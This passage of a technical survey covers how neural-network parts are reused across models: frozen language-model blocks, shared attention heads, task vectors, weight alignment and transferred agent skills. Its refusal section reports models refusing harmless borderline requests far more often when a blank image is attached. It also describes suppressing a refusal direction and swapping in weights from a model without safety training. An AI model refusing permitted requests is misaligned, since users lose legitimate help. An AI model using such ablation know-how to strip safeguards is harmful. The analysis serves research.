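They also report that the language model has to be large. In shorter training runs, the vision transformer alone scored 75.25 per cent. Adding a block from the 125-million-weight model in OPT, another Meta family, lowered the score to 71.63, while a block from the 1.3-billion-weight model raised it to 75.62. Training with the smallest OPT blocks broke down at the usual learning rate, so the researchers lowered the rate for them. Rothermel and colleagues' results suggest that this change may explain some of the difference between the small and large models.

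Pang and colleagues propose that the frozen block acts as a filter that picks out the patches that matter and amplifies their effect on the answer. As evidence, they compared the most active patches with marked outlines of the objects in each image. The active patches generally matched the outlines better in networks with the LLaMA block than in networks without it.

However, the better match had already appeared after L₁, before the activations reached the frozen block. Training with the block in place had apparently changed what the earlier layers learned, and filtering by the block cannot explain that change. The argument about how the filtered patches affect the answer also has a gap. The classifier uses only a summary token, and the equation linking the patches to that token is exact only for a linear block, which this one is not. The researchers acknowledge that they have not explained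 how the image features come to work with the frozen block.

*LM4LV* (2024) describes a later experiment that used a frozen LLaMA 2 block to remove noise from images, training only the two linear layers around it. The block consistently did better than a small trained network put in its place, so it can help even when the image encoder is not trained to adapt to it. The benefit also varied with the layer chosen, much as Pang and colleagues had found. This suggests that the particular weights matter, but the experiment does not identify what they do to the image.

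### An image encoder, a connector and a language model

Systems that answer questions about images usually contain a whole language model. *VectraYX-Vision-1B*, a small system for cybersecurity, shows how data moves through one. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) gives the sizes:

1. An image encoder from Google, called SigLIP, divides an image of 384 × 384 pixels into a grid of 27 × 27 patches and produces 1,152 numbers for each of the 729 patches.
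2. A connector with two linear layers turns each patch's numbers into a list of 2,048, the size that the language model uses for a token.
3. The program puts the 729 lists into places reserved for them among the text tokens.
4. The language model processes both kinds of token together and writes its answer.

This system combines a reused image encoder with a newly trained language model. Other systems reuse a language model as well, and what happens to its function depends on which parts are trained afterward.

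In an early system called Frozen, the image encoder was adapted to the language model. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) describes a linear map that turns the encoder's output into a short series of lists of numbers, each the same length as the list that represents a token. According to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024), the encoder and the map were trained on captioned images while the language model's seven billion weights stayed fixed. Corrections passed back through the frozen language model, so the encoder learned to produce outputs that led that model to write the right caption.

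DeepMind's Flamingo keeps both the image encoder and the original language-model blocks frozen. Its developers inserted new layers between the blocks, and these layers read from the image. *Flamingo* (2022) gives the rule for adding a new layer N to the running sum:

x′ = x + tanh(α) · N(x, image)

Each layer's α starts at zero, and tanh(0) = 0, so the joined system at first produces exactly the same output as the old language model, much as LLaMA Pro does with its copied layers. Training then brings in the image gradually.

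*The Revolution of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that systems commonly freeze the image encoder and train a connector, though some gave better answers when the encoder was trained too. The language model is often trained as well. To compare image encoders, *Let ViT Speak* (2026) freezes each encoder and fine-tunes the language model. *HAFI-VLM* (2026) trains only part of the language model, making small changes to the query and key weights in its first four layers, which determine which tokens exchange information. The weights that determine what information is exchanged stay frozen, as do all the deeper layers.

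Freezing both the image encoder and the language model makes it easier to tell what each contributes. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares image encoders this way with two different language models and reports consistent results. Among the encoders tested, those that were better at classifying images by matching them to written labels were worse at supplying features for question answering, so an encoder's score on its old task can be a poor guide to its value as a component.

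A frozen language model can also work well with activations unlike those from text. *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* (2025) reports that a frozen LLaMA 2 solved visual puzzles better with a trained image encoder than with a perfect verbal description of the picture. But the encoder had been trained on examples of the puzzles, so it may have done part of the reasoning. Researchers could check this by training a simple classifier directly on the encoder's output.

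### The same attention heads in two tasks

Scores on image tasks cannot show whether the parts of a language model still perform their old operations. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) examined this more directly in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tracing attention heads in GPT-2 Medium through two text tasks. They did not move components to another model, so they studied reuse only within one model.

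In the names task, a sentence mentions Matthew and Robert, then adds that Robert gave a ring to someone, and the model has to supply "Matthew". In the colours task, the prompt gives one worked example, then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the pencil's colour.

To find the heads involved, the researchers replaced a head's output on one prompt with its output on another and measured how much the model's preference between the two answers shifted. They started with the heads that affect the answer directly, then worked backwards through the heads that affect those. They found that the model handles both tasks in similar steps.

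| Step | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some heads detect that "Robert" appears twice | Some heads detect that "pencil" appears twice |
| 2 | Inhibition heads steer later heads away from "Robert" | Content-gathering heads pass on which object the question is about |
| 3 | Mover heads attend to "Matthew" and copy it to the output | Mover heads attend to "blue" and copy it to the output |

At each step, Merullo and colleagues kept the most important 2 per cent of heads. This gave 32 heads across the two tasks, and 25 of them, or 78 per cent, were important in both. The names task also used three inhibition heads and one head that lowers the repeated name's score, while the colours task used three content-gathering heads. The 78 per cent figure depends on the cut-off, and the researchers say they have no exact way to measure overlap. They also note that another group's circuit for comparing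 numbers in a smaller GPT-2 shares almost no heads with the names circuit.

Blocking the content-gathering heads' attention to the question's words reduced accuracy on colours from 49.6 to 35 per cent, close to picking one of the three colours at random. Doing the same to three other heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9 per cent.

The model did poorly on the colours task. Comparison with the names task suggested that this was because its inhibition heads, though active, spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. The researchers adjusted four heads in the middle layers to make this part of the circuit behave as it does in the names task, and accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. They call such interventions "ideal", so the score does not measure what the model could do unaided. More importantly, later heads responded to the new signal as expected from the names circuit.

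A mover head therefore seems to perform the same operation, copying what it attends to, whether the answer is a name or a colour. On Cummins's account, it has one causal role in supplying names and another in supplying colours. Having two roles doesn't make either task a case of co-option, because training probably selected these heads for copying in general. GPT-2 learned from general text, where repeating an earlier word is often right.

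Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, prompts with no ordinary meaning, which contained 200 Bs and Cs in varying proportions. They measured how the proportion shifted the model's preference between two answer words, neither of which was correct. Setting the outputs of 1 to 12 chosen attention heads to zero removed 65.5 to 91.6 per cent of this effect, depending on the order of the letters.

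Eight heads, chosen using only letter prompts, were then tested on a task in English. The model received sixteen reports, some that an item was open and some that it was closed, and had to judge which state had more support. Removing the eight heads' outputs lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of eight heads from the same layers. This is good evidence that the heads matter in both tasks, but weaker evidence that they do the same thing in both. The random heads may have had smaller outputs, so that removing them disturbed the model less.

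Reuse also had limits within the letter prompts. The researchers chose eight heads for one order of letters, then tested whether replacing those heads' outputs on another order reproduced the effect of changing the proportion. Scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than leaving the heads alone. Heads that work well for one order can therefore work poorly for another, even when the letters are the same.

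### Refusal when an image is attached

If engineers attach an image encoder to a frozen language model, and this only adds image tokens, the model processes text-only requests as before and its behaviour on them cannot change. An image introduces activations that the model never received in training, and fine-tuning the model can change its behaviour with or without an image. Refusal is a useful test because the model learned it before engineers attached the encoder, and they want to keep it.

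Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, tested whether attaching an irrelevant image changes how often joined models refuse harmless requests. They sent each request twice with the same wording, once as text alone and once with a blank white image, which was the same for every request. The table gives the percentage refused, without the image and then with it, for 100 neutral requests and 100 that sound risky but are harmless.

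| Model | Neutral requests | Borderline requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 |

Adding a blank image to borderline requests raised refusals by 23 to 51 points in three of the four models and had no clear effect in the fourth. Refusals by Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, rose by 28 to 32 points in three separate tests on the researchers' own computers, so the effect does not require a company's external filter. Input length does not explain the effect either, because adding harmless text with as many tokens as the image did not raise that model's refusals.

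None of these tests shows what joining the parts did to refusal. Let a be the original language model's refusal rate before the join, b the joined system's rate on text alone, and c its rate with an image. The total change is

c − a = (b − a) + (c − b)

Zhang and colleagues measured only how attaching an image changed refusals in the finished system. They did not measure how often the language model refused before it was joined to an image encoder, so their results cannot show whether joining the two changed its refusals.

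Even c − b has several possible causes. The connector might produce activations that happen to push the language model towards refusal. Safety training after the components were joined might have taught the system to be careful with images, perhaps because images often accompany risky requests. The researchers could not inspect the hosted models' training and do not claim to have found the mechanism.

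The join alone is unlikely to explain the effect, because the models reacted differently. Three other open models that accept images showed no significant rise on borderline requests. Across three generations of one open family, the shifts were 8, 1 and 28 points from oldest to newest. The blank image had the opposite effect on Pixtral-12B's safety, raising harmful answers to harmful requests from 48 to 81 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly reacted to a real blank image, but an instruction to respond only to the text and ignore any attached file raised its refusals from 14 to 40 per cent, even though nothing was attached.

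A better experiment would start from a language model with known refusal rates and join it to an image encoder twice, once training only the connector and once also fine-tuning the language model. Researchers would test each version with and without a blank image. They would also give a copy of the original model the same amount of further training on text alone, to separate the effect of adding the encoder from that of extra training.

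Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, examined the internals of joined models under different instructions, but did not vary the join. They told three models to avoid answering when uncertain, and the models then declined questions about images that they had answered before. To test whether the image still affected the response, they corrupted it and measured at each layer how much the score of the response's first token changed. The image still influenced that token. But in a refusal the token may be a word such as "Sorry", so this result alone does not show that the model still had the answer.

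Their intervention is more convincing. They subtracted the average activations for answered questions from those for declined ones to get a direction associated with declining. Suppressing it restored answers based on the image, without retraining. The direction separated answers from refusals clearly in Qwen3-VL, less clearly in LLaVA-1.6 and hardly at all in Phi-3-Vision.

Researchers found these refusal directions in joined models, so training with images may have created them. To test whether the language model's old way of refusing survives, researchers could take the refusal direction from the model before the join and suppress it in the joined system. They could also replace the joined system's MLP weights with those of a version without safety training, since most of the refusal in Zong and colleagues' transplants moved with the MLP weights. If either change removed refusals of requests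 both with and without images, the joined system would still be relying on the old components to refuse.

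## Fine-tuning changes added to a different model

Copying a weight matrix, as in the refusal experiments, overwrites what the recipient had learned in that matrix. Engineers can instead keep the recipient's weights and add to them only the change that fine-tuning made to the donor's weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) called this change a task vector in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*.

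### Task vectors

If θ_pre and θ_ft are a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, the task vector is

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

and engineers add it to a model θ of the same architecture by computing

θ_new = θ + λτ

where λ is a scale that they choose by testing on held-out examples. If θ is the donor's own starting point and λ is 1, the sum is simply the fine-tuned donor. The operation only does something new when θ is a different model, or when engineers add several changes at once or subtract one.

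Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models separately on eight image tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and satellite photographs. Adding the weight changes from two of the tasks to the pretrained model gave, on average, 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. Adding the changes from all eight gave up to 91.2 per cent. Subtracting one task's change instead reduced the largest model's accuracy on that task from 64.8 to 19.0 per cent on average, but reduced its accuracy on ImageNet only from 75.5 to 72.9 per cent.

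The control experiment used random vectors with the same size as the real change in every layer. These lowered ImageNet accuracy as much as the real change did, but left the average on the eight tasks at 60.9. The direction of a task vector therefore matters much more than its size. But in all these experiments, the models came from the same pretrained weights.

### What the two models must share

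Suppose that fine-tuning added Δ to one of the donor's weight matrices. The recipient has its own matrix W′ in that place and receives its own activations x′, so after the addition it computes

(W′ + Δ)x′ = W′x′ + Δx′

The first term, W′x′, is what the recipient's layer computed before, and the second, Δx′, is the effect of the added change. W′ doesn't have to equal the donor's matrix for the change to keep its function. But as with a copied layer, x′ has to resemble the donor's activations, and the recipient's later layers have to use Δx′ the way the donor's later layers did.

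Models that start from the same pretrained weights usually meet these conditions. Separately trained models may not, even if they compute exactly the same function. This can happen in networks with only two units.

### The same change in two equivalent networks

Take a network that computes

f(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x)

where relu is the step that sets negative values to zero. Its two units have input weights (1, −1), and f(x) is the size of x without its sign. Fine-tuning adds (1, 0), which makes the weights (2, −1) and doubles the output for positive x.

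A second network computes the same function with its units in the other order, so its input weights are (−1, 1). Adding the fine-tuning change (1, 0) gives (0, 1). The first unit now does nothing, so the network outputs zero for every negative x, and it doesn't double the output for positive x.

| Network | Input weights | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, before fine-tuning | (1, −1) | 3 | 3 |
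| First, after fine-tuning | (2, −1) | 6 | 3 |
| Second, unchanged | (−1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Second, with (1, 0) added | (0, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| Second, with (0, 1) added | (−1, 2) | 6 | 3 |

Swapping the two entries of the change before adding it restores the intended effect (last row). On Cummins's account, the causal role of the change (1, 0) is to double positive outputs in the first network and to erase negative ones in the second.

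In a larger network, a permutation matrix P records the new order of a layer's units. Reordering them does not alter what the network computes if the next layer's weights follow suit:

W₁ → PW₁ and W₂ → W₂Pᵀ

A fine-tuning change must be reordered to match the order of the hidden units in the model it is added to. If the permutation matrix P gives that reordering, the change to the weights into the hidden units, ΔW₁, becomes PΔW₁, and the change to the weights out of them, ΔW₂, becomes ΔW₂Pᵀ. P is difficult to find because even ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders, and the units of two separately trained models may correspond only roughly.

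### Changes moved between separately trained models

Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, looked for these permutations in transformers without using any data. Their method, TransFusion, pairs units with similar weights. In attention layers it must not mix units from different heads, so it first pairs whole heads by a measure that ignores the order of units inside them, then reorders the units within each pair of heads.

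The donor and recipient were CLIP models of the same design, pretrained on different collections of images. The table shows the recipient's accuracy and how it changed when the researchers added the donor's task vector at full strength (λ = 1).

| Task | Recipient | Plain addition | Addition after TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs (EuroSAT) | 49.02 | −7.62 | +4.95 |
| Textures (DTD) | 47.50 | −0.15 | +0.21 |
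| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43.42 | −5.39 | +1.10 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 45.97 | −22.00 | +3.64 |

Plain addition also damaged unrelated abilities. Adding the satellite or house-number change lowered accuracy on a separate set of pictures by about 16 points. Reordering the changes prevented this damage, keeping accuracy within half a point of its original level, but carried over little of the skill. The fine-tuned donors scored about 75 per cent on textures and well above 95 per cent on the other three tasks, so the recovery fraction is below 0.11 on all four.

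A follow-up, *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025), used a different pair of CLIP models and found that plain addition barely helped or hurt. One likely reason is that the researchers used validation data to choose the scale this time. If a change is harmful, the best scale is close to zero, so adding the change has almost no effect.

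The paper's own method, GradFix, leaves the units in place and removes part of the change. For each weight i, it computes the gradient gᵢ, the rate at which the recipient's loss rises as that weight increases. It keeps τᵢ, the change to that weight, if its direction lowers the loss, and sets it to zero otherwise. For a small enough step, the loss changes by roughly the sum of gᵢτᵢ over the entries kept, which cannot be positive. Computing the gradients requires a few labelled examples of the task. The table gives averages over five image tasks.

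| Version of the recipient | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 54.5 |
| Plain addition | 54.8 |
| Entries kept according to random signs | 54.5 |
| Fine-tuned on one example per class, no donor | 59.9 |
| GradFix with the same examples | 64.5 |
| Entries kept according to the signs of full fine-tuning | 85.7 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 94.7 |

GradFix gained 10 points. Fine-tuning on the same few examples without a donor gained 5.4, so the donor's change accounts for about 4.6 of the 10. With five examples per class, GradFix's advantage over fine-tuning shrank to 2.6 points. In a language-model test where the recipient had also been through instruction training, GradFix beat fine-tuning on the same examples by 16 points, which is stronger evidence of transfer.

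The 85.7 is less encouraging than it looks because it relies on the ideal signs, which the researchers could get only by fully fine-tuning the recipient. That version therefore already uses information from the result it is meant to reproduce. When they also flipped every disagreeing entry to the ideal sign, accuracy rose to 92.9, but then only the sizes of the entries came from the donor.

Adding changes from several donors can greatly reduce the recipient's accuracy. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned five models with different pretraining on the same task and added the combined changes to one recipient. Average accuracy fell from 54.4 to 39.6 with a simple combination, and to 9.6 with a merging method designed to resolve sign conflicts. Filtering each change with GradFix beforehand raised average accuracy to 67.4.

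### Rebuilding the effect in a model of another size

If the models have different numbers of layers or different widths, their weight matrices don't have matching shapes and nobody can add the change directly. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, avoid moving weights at all. Their method, ARIADNE, works out what fine-tuning did to the donor's activations and builds a new change that does the same in the recipient:

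1. It runs the donor before fine-tuning, the donor after fine-tuning, and the recipient on the same small set of inputs.
2. It pairs each recipient block with the donor block at about the same relative depth.
3. It finds the rotation Q that best maps the original donor's activations S onto the recipient's.
4. It computes the desired shift in the recipient's activations, D = (S_ft − S)Q.
5. It solves for the change ΔW to the last MLP matrix of the block that makes HΔW as close as possible to D, where H is that matrix's usual input. A penalty keeps ΔW small.

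The researchers moved fine-tuning changes for eight image tasks between a 12-block and a 24-block CLIP model. Moving them to the larger model raised average accuracy from 73.9 to 84.5 per cent, a recovery fraction of 0.55. Moving them to the smaller model raised it from 67.0 to 79.0 per cent, a recovery fraction of 0.43. Two earlier methods that resize and move the weights gained at most 3.2 points.

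Replacing Q with a random map left accuracy at its starting level, so the gain did not come merely from fitting weights to images of the task. Pairing the blocks in reverse order lost most of the gain when moving to a larger model, while shifting every pair by one block lost at most 2.2 points. This supports the idea that blocks at similar relative depths have similar functions. The gains were uneven across tasks, with accuracy rising by 23 points for recognising house numbers but not improving for recognising makes of car.

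Results on language models were also mixed. A change for following instructions, taken from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's score from 25.4 to 43.5 per cent, above the fine-tuned donor's 31.9. A mathematics change raised a larger recipient's score by 1.2 points and a smaller one's by 0.9, but the test had 1,319 problems, so both gains could be chance. The researchers suggest that the smaller model lacked the capacity to use the skill. That can't explain the larger model's small gain, although its donor was only 2.4 points ahead to begin with.

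ARIADNE copies the effect of a donor's component into the recipient without transferring any of the donor's weights. Its successes are therefore evidence that a skill can be expressed in another model, but they provide little evidence about whether the original weights would work there.

### Low-rank adapters

Many engineers store fine-tuning changes as LoRA adapters, which write the change to a matrix as the product of two thin ones:

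Δ = BA

A full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. An adapter with B 16 columns wide and A 16 rows high has about 131,000, which makes it much easier to share. But the recipient still computes W′x′ + BAx′, so the adapter, like any other task vector, depends on the recipient using the same input and output coordinates as the model it was trained on.

If the recipient's coordinates differ from the donor's by a rotation Q of the layer's input and a rotation U of its output, the adapter that does the old job is

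Δ′ = (UB)(AQᵀ)

Engineers could therefore realign an adapter by rotating its two thin matrices, which would not make it any larger. Without that step, an adapter moved between separately pretrained models would probably fail, as plain addition did between the CLIP models, because compressing a change does not align the models. ARIADNE is another option, since it only requires running the donor with and without its adapter. An adapter is much more likely to work when moved between models fine-tuned from the same weights, and the evidence on full-sized changes is encouraging.

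### Reasoning added to a sibling model

Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, worked with three relatives, each with eight billion weights. Meta trained Llama-3.1-Instruct from the base model Llama 3.1, and Nvidia then trained Nemotron-Nano from Llama-3.1-Instruct to reason at length. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tulu3 separately from the same base model. The researchers subtracted Llama-3.1-Instruct from Nemotron-Nano to get a reasoning change, and added it to Tulu3:

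Tulu3 + (Nemotron-Nano − Llama-3.1-Instruct)

They compared plain addition with a version in which they first aligned Tulu3 to Llama-3.1-Instruct. They aligned the feed-forward layers by reordering units and the attention layers by rotating queries and keys. The relevance of one token to another depends on the dot product of two lists of numbers, a query q and a key k, and applying the same rotation R to both leaves that product unchanged, since (Rq)·(Rk) = q·k. They also rescaled queries and keys by inverse factors, which preserves the product too. They found the alignment by matching either the models' weights or their activations.

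The first column of scores gives the researchers' published average for six hard reasoning tests, mostly in mathematics. That average doesn't match the six individual scores published with it, so the second column gives the mean calculated from those scores. The last two columns give scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question.

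| Model | Published average | Mean of six tests | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 | 29.3 | 20.7 | 83.5 | 28.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano (donor) | 69.7 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 31.9 |
| Tulu3 + change | 63.3 | 62.8 | 59.7 | 29.2 |
| Aligned by activations + change | 63.8 | 63.2 | 80.1 | 12.5 |
| Aligned by weights + change | 64.4 | 64.0 | 60.1 | 29.2 |

Plain addition closed 84 per cent of the gap by the published averages and 88 per cent by the means. The better alignment added only about one point, all of it from two short competitions. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, accuracy rose from 55.9 to 61.2 per cent, a gain of fewer than two problems on average.

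The small benefit makes sense because the models share an ancestor. Matching units by their weights produced no swaps, which suggests that separate training preserved the unit order both models inherited. Most of the improvement came from rotations.

Plain addition also lowered Tulu3's IFEval score by 24 points, to well below either parent's. The donor was good at following instructions, so the loss came from the combination rather than from a donor weakness transferred along with the reasoning. Aligning by activations prevented most of this loss but lowered the MMLU-Pro score to little better than guessing.

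The alignment may have caused some of that damage. Llama models rotate queries and keys according to each token's position, and R preserves the result only if it commutes with that rotation. The published formulas do not require this. Testing the aligned Tulu3 before adding the reasoning change would show whether alignment had changed how the model behaves, but the tables do not include that test.

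### A learned skill added to new knowledge

A recipient can also drift away from the donor because engineers have taught it new facts. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, tested whether a skill could be added afterwards. They first fine-tuned a Qwen model with seven billion weights on a set of documents. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The difference between these two stages is the skill change:

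v = θ_RL − θ_knowledge

To make v depend less on particular facts, they repeated both stages with other documents, starting the second round of reinforcement learning with the first v already added. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on new documents and added v at full strength.

In the tests, the model had to answer from memory. It had trained on encyclopaedia passages for SQuAD, long documents for LooGLE, and descriptions of software tools for ToolBench.

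| Test | Knowledge training alone | With v added |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, one passage at a time | 39.7 | 56.9 |
| SQuAD, 200 passages | 50.6 | 58.7 |
| SQuAD, 2,067 passages | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| LooGLE | 30.1 | 38.1 |
| ToolBench, 20 categories | 21.9 | 32.2 |

The ToolBench result is the most convincing evidence of a general skill. The reinforcement learning had used only film-related tools, yet the success rate rose in all 20 other categories. In one case, a model without v found that an Instagram account was private and began calling nonexistent tools, whereas the model with v reported that the account was private.

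On SQuAD, GPT-4.1 both supplied the reward during training and graded the final answers, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers in a way that GPT-4.1 accepts. Adding v to a model that had never seen the passages would show how much of the gain depends on the new knowledge.

In the one-passage test, the model learned each passage through a LoRA adapter, so the test also shows that a full-sized change can work on top of one. Both changes belonged to the same base model, so the test didn't cover moving an adapter to a different base. The larger gain in that row doesn't show that v works better with LoRA, because the number of passages differed too.

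### Whether near-orthogonality is enough

Tang and colleagues explain their results by the angle between the two changes. For matrices A and B, they compute

cos(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where ⟨A, B⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A value of 1 means that the changes point the same way, and 0 means that they are orthogonal, or at right angles. Between knowledge training and reinforcement learning, the average was about −0.002 on all three tests. Two rounds of knowledge training on different documents gave 0.031, and two rounds of reinforcement learning gave 0.026.

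The contrast suggests that the two kinds of training change the weights differently, but it is small. Even two changes of the same kind were almost orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.031, or an angle of 88.2 degrees. Ilharco and colleagues also found that changes for different image tasks were close to orthogonal, but they only speculated that this was why the changes could be added.

Tang and colleagues also prove that if A and B are orthogonal and the inputs x vary equally in all directions, the signals xA and xB do not overlap on average. The proof covers two changes to the same matrix. It does not cover changes in different layers, where the first alters the input to the second and one orthogonal change can erase the effect of another. For example, suppose a network computes v₂ · relu(v₁x), with both weights equal to 1. One change adds 1 to v₁, which doubles the output for positive x. Another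 subtracts 1 from v₂. Written as changes to (v₁, v₂), these are (1, 0) and (0, −1), which are exactly orthogonal, but together they make the output zero for every x.

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) proposes a stricter condition, weight disentanglement. Roughly, each change must affect the model's output only on inputs from its own task. Because this condition concerns the model's outputs, comparing weights cannot establish it.

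The order of training also matters. If knowledge training always produced the same change, adding v before or after it would give identical final weights. On ten LooGLE documents, Tang and colleagues found that knowledge training alone scored 32.9. Adding v afterwards raised the score to 44.6, but adding it beforehand raised it only to 36.5, less than a third of the gain. Fine-tuning the reinforcement-learned model on the new documents scored 30.3, worse than knowledge training with no skill training.

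Near-orthogonality is therefore not enough to keep a skill working through later training, although it may help two finished changes to coexist. When v was added first, knowledge training may have overwritten the skill, or v may have made the model learn the documents less well. The scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Giving that model the documents in its prompt would help, because a model that had kept the skill should then answer well without having to remember them.

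## Agent skills learned by one model and used by another

Fine-tuning stores what a model has learned as changes to its weights, which another model can use only if its own weights are compatible. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as web search or a command line, to work through a task. It can also learn a skill as text. An agent skill is a document of instructions, usually a file called SKILL.md, that is added to the model's prompt before it starts work. The agent's successes and failures on practice tasks determine what the document contains, while the model's weights stay frozen. Any language model can be given the text, but for the skill to work, the model must be able to carry out the instructions, and they must suit the way it works.

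### How practice becomes instructions

Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLOPT*, refine a skill in a repeating cycle:

1. The model attempts a batch of 40 practice tasks with the current skill in its prompt.
2. A second model, the optimiser, reads the records of successes and failures and proposes instructions to add, delete or replace.
3. The optimiser ranks the proposals, and the program applies the best few, at most four at a time.
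4. The model attempts a separate set of tasks with the edited skill. The program keeps the changes only if the score rises.

On six tests with GPT-5.5 in both roles, the final skills came from only one to four accepted updates and were 379 to 1,995 tokens long. One rule for simulated household chores is to keep a record of the places already searched.

This process fits the selection accounts of function more easily than gradient training does. The program compares different versions of the text, and the surviving rules are there because they raised the score. But it selects them for raising one model's score on one kind of task.

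It is also not always clear which model learned the skill, because in most of these runs GPT-5.5 was the optimiser even when a smaller model did the practising. When two smaller models acted as their own optimisers, their gains were 56 to 74 per cent of those they made with GPT-5.5 as the optimiser.

*SKILLREVISE* (2026) describes a method that revises a skill up to three times and reruns the same task after each revision, without separate validation tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 36.05 per cent of SkillsBench, a collection of professional tasks, without a skill, 39.53 per cent with a skill written in one go, and 61.63 per cent after revision. Part of the gain from revision may come from having several tries with feedback from the grader. Rerunning the first draft equally often would show how much. The paper also reports that revised skills help other models and work in other task environments. The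 result in other environments matters more, because a skill revised on one task might help another model on that task just by containing hints about it.

### What the retention ratio measures

In *SKILLADAM* (2026), researchers from Renmin University and Tencent used a similar cycle, but allowed only smaller edits after changes that had helped some tasks and hurt others. They refined skills with GPT-5.5, gave them unchanged to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and calculated

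retention = recipient's score with the skill / source model's score with the skill

Average retention over six tests was 81.3 per cent. This figure includes what the recipient could already do, so it is not the share of the skill that transferred. Without the skill, GPT-5.4-mini would still score 57 per cent on this measure. The last column of the table gives this baseline for each test.

| Test | GPT-5.5, without → with skill | GPT-5.4-mini, without → with skill | Retention | Retention with no skill |
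|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (quiz questions) | 77.7 → 87.5 | 75.9 → 78.9 | 90.2% | 86.7% |
| DocVQA (document images) | 78.8 → 92.3 | 71.4 → 91.2 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 41.8 → 81.1 | 36.1 → 65.0 | 80.1% | 44.5% |
| ALFWorld (simulated chores) | 83.6 → 89.6 | 73.1 → 82.8 | 92.4% | 81.6% |
| LiveMath (questions about theorems) | 37.6 → 67.7 | 14.7 → 33.1 | 48.9% | 21.7% |
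| OfficeQA (US Treasury bulletins) | 33.1 → 72.1 | 22.1 → 55.8 | 77.4% | 30.7% |

The SearchQA skill had higher retention than the OfficeQA skill, but it raised the smaller model's score by only 3.0 points, compared with 33.7 for the OfficeQA skill. The researchers also transferred skills made with Yang and colleagues' method. Two of these had the same retention, 76.1 per cent, but one raised the spreadsheet score from 36.1 to 61.4, while the ALFWorld score with the other was 66.4, lower than the 73.1 without a skill. That drop may not be real, because it amounts to nine of 134 episodes and the baseline came from the earlier paper.

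The gain over no skill is more informative. On average, the skills in the table added 23.0 points to GPT-5.5's score and 18.9 to GPT-5.4-mini's, so the smaller model got 82 per cent of the source model's gain. This is close to 81.3 only by coincidence, since the share was 31 per cent on SearchQA and 162 per cent on ALFWorld. A recovery fraction would also subtract the recipient's starting score, but its denominator would include GPT-5.5's general advantage over the smaller model.

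### Moves between models, programs and tests

A fairer comparison is between the transferred skill and the one the recipient develops through its own practice. Yang and colleagues published scores for this comparison in eight transfers. In the first four, a skill refined with GPT-5.4 went to a smaller model. In the other four, GPT-5.5 used the skill throughout, but the skill moved between OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two agent programs that let a model run commands and edit files. The last column gives the transferred skill's gain as a share of the gain from the recipient's own skill.

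| Move | Test | No skill | Transferred skill | Own skill | Share of own gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4-mini | Spreadsheets | 36.1 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4-nano | Spreadsheets | 23.5 | 26.5 | 42.5 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4-mini | LiveMath | 14.7 | 19.2 | 32.8 | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4-nano | LiveMath | 23.2 | 28.8 | 27.2 | 140% |
| Codex → Claude Code | Spreadsheets | 22.1 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 102% |
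| Claude Code → Codex | Spreadsheets | 27.5 | 71.1 | 85.0 | 76% |
| Codex → Claude Code | LiveMath | 40.8 | 42.4 | 56.5 | 10% |
| Claude Code → Codex | LiveMath | 35.2 | 48.0 | 78.4 | 30% |

Every transferred skill beat no skill, but the gain varied widely as a share of the gain from the model's own skill. LiveMath scores mostly move in steps of 0.8 points, so the test probably has about 125 questions. If so, the 140 per cent on LiveMath reflects a difference of only two answers, because the transferred skill added seven correct answers and the model's own skill added five.

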